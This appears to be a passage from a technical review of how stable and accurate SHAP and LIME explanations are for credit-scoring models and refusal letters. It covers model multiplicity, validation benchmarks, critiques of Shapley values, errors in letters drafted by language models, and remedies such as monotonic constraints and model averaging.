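Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that cost-sensitive training mixes two kinds of information, because a feature's importance then depends on both who defaults and how much they borrowed. A few very large loans could strongly influence that importance. Whether the extra instability is worth accepting depends on the savings. Compared with treating all applicants alike, ordinary XGBoost reduced costs by 47.5% on average and the cost-sensitive version by 49.1%, but the cost-sensitive version had a lower AUC (0.803 versus 0.837). On this cost measure, a lender would be accepting less stable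 explanations for a small gain. The gain was much larger on another cost measure, which uses the predicted probabilities directly.

The design makes it hard to say why rare defaults cause instability. The researchers kept the number of training loans constant and included every available defaulter at the 30% level, so each model at 1% learned from one-thirtieth as many defaulters. The 25 samples at 30% also all contained the same defaulters, while two random samples at 1% would share only about 3% of theirs. Some of the extra instability may come from having fewer defaulters, and mostly different ones in each sample, rather than from the low default rate itself. If so, a large bank with a 1% default rate and 20,000 defaulters may have much more stable explanations than a small lender with the same rate and 200 defaulters.

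Two other choices limit what the results show about adverse action notices. The rank measure covers any feature that reaches the top ten, and one of the datasets has only ten features, so the measure mixes the main reasons with trivial ones. The researchers also computed SHAP with a sampling method, so some of the variation between samples may be noise from the explainer.

Adding artificial defaulters to the data does not reliably make explanations more stable. Văduva and colleagues tried SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. On German Credit, where 30% of the loans are bad, the forest's CIES fell slightly, from 0.973 to 0.959, and XGBoost's rose from 0.894 to 0.910. On a staff turnover dataset, where only 16% of employees had left, LightGBM's CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.700.

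### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Model multiplicity means that many models predict about equally well but treat individual cases differently. It is common in credit data because many features carry similar information.

Suppose late payments in the past 6 months and in the past 12 months predict default almost equally well. On one sample of loans, the 6-month feature separates defaulters slightly better, so the algorithm splits on it. The 12-month feature then adds little, so the trees hardly use it. On another sample, the 12-month feature separates defaulters slightly better, and the trees hardly use the 6-month feature. An applicant who was late in both periods gets nearly the same PD from both models, but the correct attributions go to the 6-month feature in one model and to the 12-month feature in the other.

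In this case, the letter would probably list "late payments" either way. The change matters more when the competing features have different meanings. If heavy credit use and frequent applications for credit tend to occur together, one model may rely on credit use and the next on applications. The applicant would then receive different reasons depending on the model, and those reasons call for different actions.

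The 100 credit card models had AUCs within 0.007 of one another, yet some features moved dozens of places in the rankings, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar reasons. Most of this movement probably comes from differences between the models, though path-dependent SHAP values could have added to it. To isolate those differences, a lender should use interventional SHAP values with fixed background data.

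This kind of instability can make the reason in a lender's letter less useful to the applicant, even when the reason is accurate. Regulation B requires the reasons for the decision the lender actually made, so a lender can reasonably defend a letter that describes the model it used, even if another model would have produced a different reason. But if changing the seed would have changed the reason, the stated reason partly reflects an arbitrary choice made during training. The applicant may spend months acting on it, only for the next version of the model to rely on something else.

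Multiplicity can also change the decision. If the cut-off is a PD of 5%, an applicant whose PD is 4.9% under one model and 5.2% under another is approved under the first and refused under the second. This can happen even when the two models have similar AUCs. A retraining test should therefore record how many decisions change, as well as how many reasons change.

### Explanations that drift over time

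Differences between this year's refusal letters and last year's may come from different applicants, new background data or a new model. To separate these causes, the lender can keep a fixed panel of past applicants and explain their decisions with each version of the model and background data.

Suppose a lender keeps a panel of 1,000 refused applicants. It retrains last year's model several times on new samples of last year's loans, and the main reason for refusal changes for 60 people on average. It then trains a model on this year's loans, keeping the old background data, and the main reason changes for 150. Ordinary retraining could account for roughly 60 of those. The other 90 or so suggest that what predicts default has changed, and a validator can ask whether that is plausible. Replacing only the background data would show how many reasons change because of the new comparison group.

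Without the figure of 60, the lender might mistake the ordinary effects of retraining for a change in the economy, or dismiss a real change as noise.

Checking a model's accuracy over time does not show whether its explanations are stable. Uddin and Aziz trained their models on the earliest three-quarters of the fraud data and tested them on the rest. XGBoost's AUC changed by only 0.007, which they regard as evidence that it is stable enough to use, but they did not compare the explanations from the two periods. They recommend retraining the fraud system every 30 to 90 days and documenting how its SHAP values drift. That would mean four to twelve versions a year, each of which could change the reasons an analyst sees for the same kind of payment.

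### How stable is stable enough

None of the supervisory texts described earlier sets a threshold for stable explanations, and researchers haven't agreed on one either. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, by Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck, argues that the field lacks standard methods for measuring stability and proposes a set of global and local measures.

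Uddin and Aziz treat a Kendall's W above 0.7 as high stability, suitable for regulatory documentation, and a value below 0.5 as low. They link this to SR 11-7, but that guidance, now withdrawn, contained no such figure. The rating also depends on which features are included. The same 100 credit card models would rate as high on all 79 features, with a W of 0.98, but as low on the six most variable ones, with a W of 0.34.

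The meaning of W also depends on the number of models. A W of 0.7 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.4 between two rankings, but to an average pairwise correlation of 0.69 among 30. A lender that retrained its model once could therefore pass the same threshold with much weaker agreement than one that retrained it 29 times.

Statistical significance is an even weaker standard, because it shows only that the rankings are not random. The W of 0.34 for the six unstable features was highly significant, but with 100 models and six features, a W of about 0.02 would reach the usual 5% level.

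Văduva and colleagues label explanations with CIES scores above 0.8 as highly credible. On the German Credit dataset, all four models exceed this threshold with TreeSHAP, and none does with LIME. But an explanation can score well above 0.8 even when its main reason changes in every altered copy, as in the example that scored 0.97.

Hwang and colleagues compare explanations against a simulated reference instead of a fixed number. They simulate rankings that start in the same order, shuffle each one randomly by a controlled amount, and use the average disagreement between them as the reference. They then report how often real explanations disagree by more. This method adjusts for the number of features, which matters because chance agreement is much higher when there are few. With four features, two random lists of two reasons have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39, not far below the 0.56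 in the worked example. But someone still has to choose how much shuffling to allow, and the researchers caution that exceeding the reference does not prove practical harm.

For refusals, it would be more useful to set a threshold for the share of applicants whose stated reasons change. The acceptable share should depend on the test. It should be close to zero when a lender reruns the explainer, because the model and the applicants stay the same. Some changes are unavoidable after retraining, and the lender could compare their number with the number it gets from new samples of the same loans. The lender should also separate near-ties from large changes. Two reasons worth 5.4 and 5.3 points may swap places without misleading anyone, but a reason that falls from 10 points to 1 could mislead an applicant.

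The number of applicants in the test limits how strict a threshold can be. If a lender reruns its explainer for 300 randomly chosen refusals and no reasons change, the true rate of changed reasons could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year, that would be up to about 500 letters whose reasons would change on a rerun.

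## Checking that an explanation is correct

A stable explanation can still be wrong, and a lender can't check it against its loan records, which show which borrowers defaulted but not how much each feature contributed to anyone's PD. Researchers therefore test explainers in cases where they know the correct attributions, either because they built the data themselves or because the model is simple enough to work out by hand. They also change the features that an explanation names and measure how much the PD moves.

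### Artificial loans with a known ranking

In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbó (2022) created 250 artificial datasets. Each had 50,000 to 150,000 loans and a default rate of 3% to 7%, and the datasets averaged about 71 features.

Each feature's values were drawn from one distribution for defaulters and another for everyone else. The less the two distributions overlap, the better the feature separates the groups. The feature was then degraded by adding random noise to some values, moving others to the wrong borrowers and deleting others. The overlap and each of the three kinds of damage have a value between 0 and 1. The sum of these four values determines the feature's true rank, and the feature with the lowest sum is the most important.

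They trained two models on each dataset, XGBoost with 80 small trees and a neural network with four hidden layers. The average AUC was 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.831 for the neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP and with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the borrowers and measures how much worse the model predicts.

To compare these rankings with the true one, they used rank-biased overlap:

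RBO = (1 − ρ) × Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ × A(d), summed over every depth d.

A(d) is the share of the top d features that the two rankings have in common, and a score of 1 means the rankings are identical. The top ten features carry about three-quarters of the weight when ρ = 0.925 and about a quarter when ρ = 0.99. The last column of this table, which is not from the study, gives the average score that two unrelated rankings of 71 features would get under the usual version of the measure.

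| Model and weighting | SHAP | Permutation importance | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, whole ranking | 0.897 | 0.861 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost, mainly the top features | 0.663 | 0.564 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, whole ranking | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.72 |
| Neural network, mainly the top features | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.19 |

SHAP did better than permutation importance on XGBoost, and the two did about equally well on the neural network. Unrelated rankings would already score 0.72, so a score of 0.897 is further from full agreement than it looks. On either weighting, SHAP with XGBoost gets roughly 60% of the way from chance to full agreement. With the weight on the top features, SHAP's score for XGBoost ranged from 0.337 to 0.867 across datasets. In one dataset with 76 features, SHAP ranked the most important feature correctly but placed the second and third 10th and 15th.

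Some of these errors may come from the benchmark. Adding the four numbers treats them as equally harmful, but a feature with an overlap of 0.9 barely separates defaulters from other borrowers, even if its values are clean. The benchmark can still rank it above a feature with much less overlap but dirtier data. An explainer that reversed that ranking might be right about the model and still get a lower score.

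The features were also almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, while real credit features often move together. A shorter account by the same economists, Alonso Robisco and Carbo, includes one dataset in which the ten most important features have correlations of 0.4. SHAP again ranked the most important feature first, and it ranked the second most important 3rd and the third 8th. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset, which XGBoost predicted unusually well (AUC 0.95). All these tests use average importance, so they can't show whether the reasons given for one applicant's result were right.

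### Altering the features an explanation names

A lender can test an explanation on its own model, without artificial data. If the explanation is right, replacing the values of the features in the explanation should change the PD more than replacing the values of other features. FinRegLab's researchers used this kind of test, and the infidelity measure described earlier is a score based on the same idea.

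The result can depend on where the test starts. In the two-tree model, the applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a short history has a PD of 45%. A deletion test replaces her values one at a time with those of a low-risk borrower, and gives the best score to the ranking that lowers the PD fastest. Replacing the missed payment lowers her PD to 10%. Replacing the short history next lowers it to 5%, while replacing the high debt instead would leave it at 10%, because debt has no effect without a missed payment. The deletion test therefore ranks short history second.

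An insertion test starts with the low-risk borrower, whose PD is 5%, and adds the applicant's values. The missed payment raises the PD to 20%. Adding high debt next raises it to 40%, while adding the short history instead raises it only to 25%, so high debt ranks second in this test. Both tests use the right model without any sampling, but a letter that is correct under one would be incorrect under the other.

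Altered cases can also be impossible. If a borrower has been late twice in the past 6 months, a test that sets her late payments over 12 months to zero creates a borrower who can't exist. No past loan shows how the model should treat her, so a large change in the PD may reflect only the odd combination. A tester could instead delete the feature and retrain, but that tests a different model. The new model would probably use the 6-month feature in place of the 12-month one and predict just as well, even if the old model had relied entirely on the 12-month one.

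### Models that a person can work out

A simpler check is to run the explainer on a model whose workings are known. In a logistic regression, a feature's contribution to the log-odds is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and the applicant has missed two payments against an average of 0.3, the contribution is 0.8 × (2 − 0.3) = 1.36, and interventional SHAP should return exactly that value.

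An explainer can pass this test and still fail on trees, because a logistic regression without added terms has no interactions. A validator could therefore also run the lender's software on a small tree model, such as the two-tree one, and compare the results with attributions calculated by hand. If the software returns 23.4, 5.4 and 4.0, it is computing interventional values against all borrowers. If it returns 26.4, 2.4 and 4.0, it is still on the path-dependent setting. This test catches mistakes in the software and its settings, but it can't settle whether Shapley values are the right thing to compute.

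### Objections to Shapley values

One objection concerns correlated features. Suppose a model uses only late payments in the past 6 months, and gives a PD of 12% to borrowers who have any and 2% to everyone else. One borrower in ten has late payments, so the average PD is 3%. The data also contain an unused 12-month feature that matches the 6-month one for every borrower. For a late payer, interventional SHAP assigns all 9 percentage points above the average to the 6-month feature. Fully conditional SHAP assigns 4.5 points to each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other.

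Critics can therefore object that the conditional version gives half the points to a feature the model doesn't use, and that the interventional version relies on combinations of values that no borrower has. The first fault is worse in a refusal letter, because US rules require factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Combining the two features into "late payments" also removes the disagreement here, because both versions give a total of 9 points.

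The problem may be smaller in practice than in examples built to show it. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) found that interventional and path-dependent SHAP gave very similar results on a real credit database, even with correlated features. But Filom and colleagues found that the ranking can depend on the order of the splits, so each lender has reason to compare the two methods on its own model.

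*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

A small example shows how an explanation can give weight to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment, and anyone with both a short history and high debt. Half of all borrowers have each of these three characteristics, independently of the others, so the lender refuses 62.5% of borrowers. One applicant has a missed payment, a short history and low debt. Her missed payment guarantees the refusal. Without it, she would be approved whatever the length of her history, because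 her debt is low.

SHAP still gives her short history a positive attribution. Applied to the decision itself, with refusal counted as 100% and approval as 0%, it assigns about 41.7 points to the missed payment, 4.2 to the short history and −8.3 to the low debt, so a letter giving two reasons would include the short history. Those 4.2 points come from the orders in which SHAP adds the short history first, when her debt is still unknown and might be high. Comparing her only with approved borrowers makes this worse, raising the short history's attribution to 11.1 points.

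Defenders can answer that SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a comparison group, and was never meant to find what guarantees a decision. A short history does make refusal more likely for borrowers in general. In later work with colleagues, Huang and Marques-Silva traced the failures to the choice of v, the function that fills in absent features, and proposed replacements. On that view, Shapley's formula is sound, but SHAP applies it to the wrong quantity.

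Neither answer helps the applicant whose letter wrongly lists her short history as a reason. But the lender can easily detect this error in any single letter. It can check whether changing each stated reason would ever affect the result, both with the other stated reasons left as they are and with them changed, while the applicant's remaining values stay fixed. Changing her history never affects the result, so the lender should remove it from her letter.

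### When methods disagree

SHAP and LIME can rank the same model's features differently. When Pratama and Tseng compared the two on their combined credit model, the methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Kendall's τ, which measures rank agreement and equals 1 for identical orders, was 0.43 across the eight shared features. With so few features, that value is not statistically significant. Some of the difference may arise because they explained 100 applicants with SHAP but only 50 with LIME.

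Their system averaged the two sets of scores before choosing an applicant's main factors. They concluded this was a mistake, because averaging two conflicting rankings does not produce a consensus.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that leading explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners often choose between them using ad hoc rules of thumb. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that such explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. The lender picks the method, so if several are defensible, it can pick the one that suits it, and the applicant has no neutral standard to appeal to.

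This argument is strong against a lender that chooses after seeing the results. It gives weaker support to the claim that no choice is better than another, because the methods answer different questions. Once a regulator or lender decides which question a letter should answer, many of the options no longer apply, though choices such as the comparison group remain. Researchers have also shown that a firm can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes this limit for SHAP.

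### What the model uses and what causes default

Even a perfect attribution explains the model's prediction, not what causes a borrower to default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this limit of SHAP as "correlation not cause". Suppose people who are short of money apply for credit more often, and a model raises the PD for each recent application. SHAP correctly attributes part of an applicant's PD to her recent applications. If she stops applying, her PD will fall, but she will be just as short of money and as likely to default.

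A feature can also matter a lot but receive little attribution. In Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression, a previous default and the loan's interest rate were among the strongest signs of risk. In their combined model, SHAP ranked the interest rate twelfth of 17 columns and the previous default sixteenth. The combined model relied on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects both.

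A letter based on those attributions would leave out the previous default, even though the default helped determine the grade and therefore the decision. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a letter could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant. She would also learn very little from "loan grade" as a reason. A lender that feeds one score into another has to explain both, and SHAP applied to the final model explains only the final score.

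### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant may care more about whether the model was right than about what it used. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), the German researchers SmarterArticles cites on this point, define a decision as correct if it matches what the applicant's true features warrant, given the level of risk the lender accepts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves that three common kinds of explanation can't establish that a decision is wrong in this sense, even together with sound common sense. The three are counterfactuals, LIME, and Anchors, which finds a few feature values that nearly always lead to the same decision.

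The counterexample has one feature, x, which equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. Its model wrongly estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so the lender approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

The model estimates a 40% chance for an applicant at 0.2 and refuses her. The refusal is correct because her true chance is 20%. A counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone at 0.26. She may reasonably object that two people so alike should get the same decision. They should, but the model's mistake is approving the other person. The conflict between the two decisions proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near her.

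LIME has the same weakness. Near x = 0.7, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, so LIME's coefficient has the wrong sign. Yet the model estimates 60% for an applicant at 0.7 and correctly approves her.

The proofs hold, but Freiesleben and colleagues did not prove them for ordinary SHAP values, the method most lenders use. The same reasoning probably extends to those values. They also ask whether an explanation is sufficient to overturn a decision, while an applicant usually needs only a good enough reason for a person to look at her file at first. They accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, but a weak one because most models have errors somewhere.

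They recommend three other kinds of evidence. An applicant could show that the lender used wrong data about her, that it overlooked facts that would change the decision, or that equally good models give different decisions in her case. If 70 of 100 such models reject her application and 30 approve it, at least 30 of them must be wrong, whichever decision is correct.

The split between the models shows that the decision to refuse her depended on arbitrary choices in training, which is a fair reason to ask for a review. It doesn't mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being a mistake. If refusal is the correct decision, the 30 models that approved her are wrong and the lender was right. The lender would have to train all those models, a burden the researchers acknowledge.

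Wrong data are the most practical ground for contesting a decision, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Suppose an applicant's file contains two missed payments that belong to someone else. The nearest counterfactual may be that she would have been approved with $3,000 less debt, which leaves out the missed payments. A list of attributions would probably include them. The paper proposes letting people run a limited number of their own queries, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to see their data and test other values. In their view, the GDPR arguably gives people these rights already, a broader reading than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling required.

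### Explanations written by language models

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that some financial institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into sentences for staff, and warns that the text may be plausible but unfaithful. The text may misdescribe the SHAP values, which may themselves misdescribe the model.

Pratama and Tseng audited such a system in August 2026. They gave Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, an applicant's PD, her profile and her four main factors, each marked as increasing or decreasing risk. They asked for two or three sentences and set the model to choose the most likely word each time, so its answer would be the same on every run.

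The audited applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented her home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Her probability of default (PD) was 94%. The language model's explanation attributed this to her age, income, home ownership status and venture, but her age, income and venture had all lowered her PD. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect, and included age, which was not among the four factors given to the language model.

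One applicant and one small model can't give an error rate, as Pratama and Tseng stress. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, provide one. They trained a random forest on German Credit, computed TreeSHAP values for 100 refused applicants, and had five language models explain each refusal from the top three features. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the SHAP values. When the researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand, 94 were entirely correct. These are the shares of claims that each model got right on German Credit:

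| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

None of these is among the strongest models at the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But even 98% is too low for letters that nobody checks. At that rate, with three features in each letter, 100 letters would contain about six errors, spread over two to six letters. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would send 1,000 to 3,000 letters that give the wrong direction for at least one feature.

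Most of the errors sounded reasonable. Across the credit data and three datasets on other subjects, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. In German Credit, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, as did a credit history labelled "critical", and GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. In their audit, Pratama and Tseng also suspect that the language model's general expectations about credit override the numbers it receives. Such expectations are a poor guide to individual cases. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, income raised the PD for about half the applicants whose predictions they explained and lowered it for the others.

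In German Credit, GPT-4o mini's text named the right main feature for 90% of men but only 65% of women. The model tended to put the checking account first even when another feature had a larger SHAP value. This mistake affected women more often because the checking account was the true top feature for only 38% of them, compared with 57% of men. Hiding the applicants' sex from the language model would not fix this, because the error comes from the other features.

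Software can catch many of these mistakes before a letter goes out. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every feature in the text was among those supplied, that its stated direction matches the attribution, and that the text includes the largest factor. If a check fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) returns errors in rank, direction or value to the language model for correction. Extracting the claims from the text can itself introduce errors, as it did six times in the hand check.

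For a US refusal letter, a lender could use the template every time. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but not to explain how each one affected the decision, so a list of accurate phrases is enough. Using the template also avoids the risk that a language model misstates the direction of a feature's effect. Staff who want a fuller account could still use generated text, with the attributions beside it. These checks compare the text only with the attributions, so if SHAP overstated how much an applicant's short history contributed to the refusal, a letter citing it would still pass.

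## Making explanations steadier

A lender can steady its explanations by changing the explainer, the features, the model or the way it releases new versions. Each remedy addresses a different source of instability. For example, taking more samples reduces the noise in LIME's explanations but won't stop a retrained model from relying on a different feature.

| Source of instability | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence of steadier explanations |
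|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | Exact TreeSHAP, or more samples | Computing time | Measured |
| Changed settings | Fix and record them | Very little | Follows from the calculation |
| Correlated features | Drop duplicates or attribute to groups | Less specific reasons | Measured for groups; common advice for dropping |
| Effects that change direction | Monotonic constraints | Usually a little accuracy | Cost measured, effect on stability not |
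| Leaves with few loans | Shallower trees, stronger regularisation | Some accuracy | Common advice |
| Arbitrary choices in training | Average several models | Many times the computing | Measured |
| New loans at retraining | Compare reasons before release | Staff time | Finds changes but doesn't prevent them |

### Settling the explainer

A lender that built its own ensemble can remove sampling noise by using TreeSHAP. It should also use the same SHAP version, treatment of absent features, output scale and background data for every explanation. Before settling on the background data, it should draw several samples of the planned size and check that they produce the same main reasons.

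LIME and KernelSHAP explanations become steadier with more samples. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that reruns of both methods agreed more closely as the number of samples rose. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* suggests about 2,000 samples for KernelSHAP with 25 features and at least 10,000 with 100 features. With 10,000 samples instead of the 1,000 in the earlier timing example, one explanation would take about 28 minutes.

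### What a fixed seed hides

Fixing the random seed makes an arbitrary explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary. Suppose LIME ranks credit use first for an applicant with 60% of seeds and missed payments first with the other 40%. If the lender fixes a seed from the second group, every rerun will put missed payments first. An auditor would find perfect agreement between runs, even though the main reason depends on the choice of seed.

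The lender should vary the seed during testing and fix it only for production. If the main reasons change from seed to seed, the lender can take more samples until the reasons stop changing. If two reasons are still nearly tied, giving both is safer.

Retraining a model on different data can also change how it ranks features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds but no random sampling of loans or features, and all 50 ranked the features identically. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of features had unstable rankings, and the least stable pair changed order about half the time.

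### Correlated features

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank them in opposite orders. In the earlier example, two models rely on different measures of late payments. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. An explanation can avoid this by giving up completeness and not ranking the two features against each other.

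The order of two correlated features is a coin flip, as they describe it, only in the worst case. In their artificial credit data, income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places only 8% of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never swapped, because one mattered much more than the other. A lender therefore needs to worry mainly about features that are both correlated and similarly important.

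The simplest remedy is to drop one of two nearly duplicate features. This common advice clearly stops the two from swapping as reasons, but the experiments described here did not measure how much it steadies the remaining reasons. The lender should compare the model's accuracy with and without the feature, then keep the same choice when it retrains.

The alternative is to keep both features and report them as a group. Suppose one model attributes 5.0 points to late payments over 6 months and 0.3 to those over 12, while the next attributes 0.5 and 4.7. The separate attributions have almost reversed, but the totals are 5.3 and 5.2. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) compared two similar models and found that their explanations differed less for groups than for single features. When the groups depended only weakly on one another,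 the group explanations differed by about as much as the models' predictions did.

Grouping features loses detail, and it works only when the features share a meaning, which credit use and recent applications, for example, do not. For model documentation, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total attribution and how often its members swap places, and describing the members as interchangeable. This description suits a validator better than an applicant, because applicants are entitled to specific reasons.

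### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint stops the predicted risk from moving in the wrong direction as a feature changes. For example, it can ensure that another missed payment never lowers the PD if everything else stays the same.

XGBoost enforces the constraint that predicted risk can't fall as missed payments rise, and it does so as it builds each tree. Suppose a split on missed payments would give an output of 0.1 to borrowers with none and 0.5 to the others. XGBoost allows this split because the output rises with missed payments, and would reject it if the outputs were reversed. It then uses the midpoint, 0.3, as a limit for later splits, so no leaf on the side without missed payments can go above 0.3 and no leaf on the other side can go below it. Without this limit, a later split on income could undo the ordering. Since no tree's output falls as missed payments rise, the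 sum of the trees' outputs can't fall either.

LightGBM also restricts splits and leaf values, while CatBoost adjusts the leaf values at each boosting step, according to Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*. He compared constrained and unconstrained versions of all three programs on five public datasets. These are the average relative changes, where the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities:

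| Dataset | Features constrained | AUC lost | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. But for a model with an AUC of 0.78, a 1.1% loss is about 0.009, as much as Sparebanken Møre gained by moving from logistic regression to LightGBM. The bankruptcy result is a reason not to constrain dozens of features at once, especially if the lender uses the PDs to set prices. Koklev left a feature unconstrained when the evidence about its direction was mixed.

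Some lenders will want the constraint no matter how much accuracy they lose. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) treats a model that breaks such a rule as inadmissible, however accurate it is. On that view, the rule must hold for every possible applicant. Training the model with the constraint can guarantee this, but testing it on past loans can't.

Koklev measured accuracy, not the stability of explanations, but constraints should make explanations steadier in one way. If an applicant has more missed payments than every background borrower, interventional SHAP can't give missed payments a negative attribution in a constrained model, even after it is retrained, because replacing a background borrower's value with hers never lowers the output. Path-dependent SHAP doesn't guarantee this, because the mix of borrowers also changes from branch to branch. Constraints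 also don't determine which correlated feature the trees use, so the trees can still rely on either measure of late payments when both have the same constraint.

Koklev also cites Alonso-Robisco and colleagues (2025) among studies that impose monotonicity or other structural constraints on credit models during training. He notes that such studies typically use only one or two datasets, so they can't show when the constraints substantially reduce predictive performance.

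### Shallower trees and stronger regularisation

Shallower trees put fewer features on each path, so there are fewer interactions for SHAP to divide. Regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, reduces the influence of leaves with little data. In XGBoost, the output of a leaf is

−G / (H + λ),

before the program scales it by the learning rate. G is the sum of the prediction errors in the leaf (predicted PD minus outcome), H is the sum of PD × (1 − PD) over its loans, and λ is the penalty. For 40 loans with a PD of 5%, H is 1.9, so raising λ from 0 to 10 cuts the output by 84%. For 4,000 such loans, H is 190 and the cut is only 5%. Small leaves are the ones most likely to change with a new sample of loans, so a larger λ should make attributions steadier. But it may also suppress a real pattern among a small group of borrowers.

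Both remedies are common advice, but none of the credit experiments described here tested either one on its own. The comparison by Văduva and colleagues gives little support to the idea that shallow trees always produce steadier explanations. Their random forest had the deepest trees and the most stable explanations, while XGBoost had trees of at most five levels and the least stable explanations. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that depth helps either.

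The same comparison suggests that a lender should try another boosting program before giving up accuracy for steadier explanations. On German Credit, CatBoost classified 79.5% of the test loans correctly and XGBoost 79.0%, a difference of one loan in 200, but CatBoost's TreeSHAP explanations were clearly steadier.

### Averaging over several models

Averaging explanations across models can reduce the effect of boosting's arbitrary choices between correlated features. Once an early tree splits on one of these features, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on it too. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* tested the effect on artificial data with groups of five correlated features. Rankings from a single model with about 15,000 trees had an average Spearman correlation of 0.938 between repeated runs, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model.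 Averaging the SHAP values of 30 separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.977. It also lowered the prediction error from 0.613 to 0.576, but took more than five times as long as the tuned model.

The gain was much larger on a medical dataset in which many features measure nearly the same thing. The correlation rose from 0.376 for a single model to 0.862 for models that differed only in random seed, and to 0.925 for models with deliberately varied settings.

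The results on credit data are less dramatic. By averaging 25 models on German Credit, Caraker and colleagues cut the rate at which job type and telephone ownership swapped places from 40% to zero. Neither feature is among the four most important on average, so this is weak evidence about the main reasons for a decision. Loan length and loan amount scored 0.44 and 0.43 in the averaged ranking, close enough that another set of 25 models might reverse them. On the Taiwan card data, even with 25 models, correlated pairs swapped 4% of the time on average, and the bills from two neighbouring months swapped 16% of the time.

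The number of models a lender needs depends on how close the features are. Caraker and colleagues give the minimum as

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between two features' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. This keeps the chance of the wrong order to about 5%. If σ is 0.5 points and Δ is 0.2, the lender needs 17 models. If Δ is 0.05, it needs 271, and reporting a tie makes more sense.

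**The averaged model must also make the decision.** Suppose model A attributes 3.0 points to credit use and 0.4 to recent applications, while model B attributes 0.4 to credit use and 3.0 to recent applications. The average is 1.7 points each. If the lender refused the applicant using model A alone, a letter based on the average would overstate the role of her recent applications. If the lender decides by the average of both models' outputs, 1.7 points each is exactly right, because SHAP values add across models. This requires the lender to average outputs and attributions on the same scale, either log-odds or probability.

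Averaging 25 copies of an ensemble the size of Zhao and Cochran's would mean running more than 35,000 trees per applicant. The models must also differ, because averaging near-identical ones adds computing and brings no benefit (*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, 2026). XGBoost models that differ only in seed and use no random sampling would have this problem.

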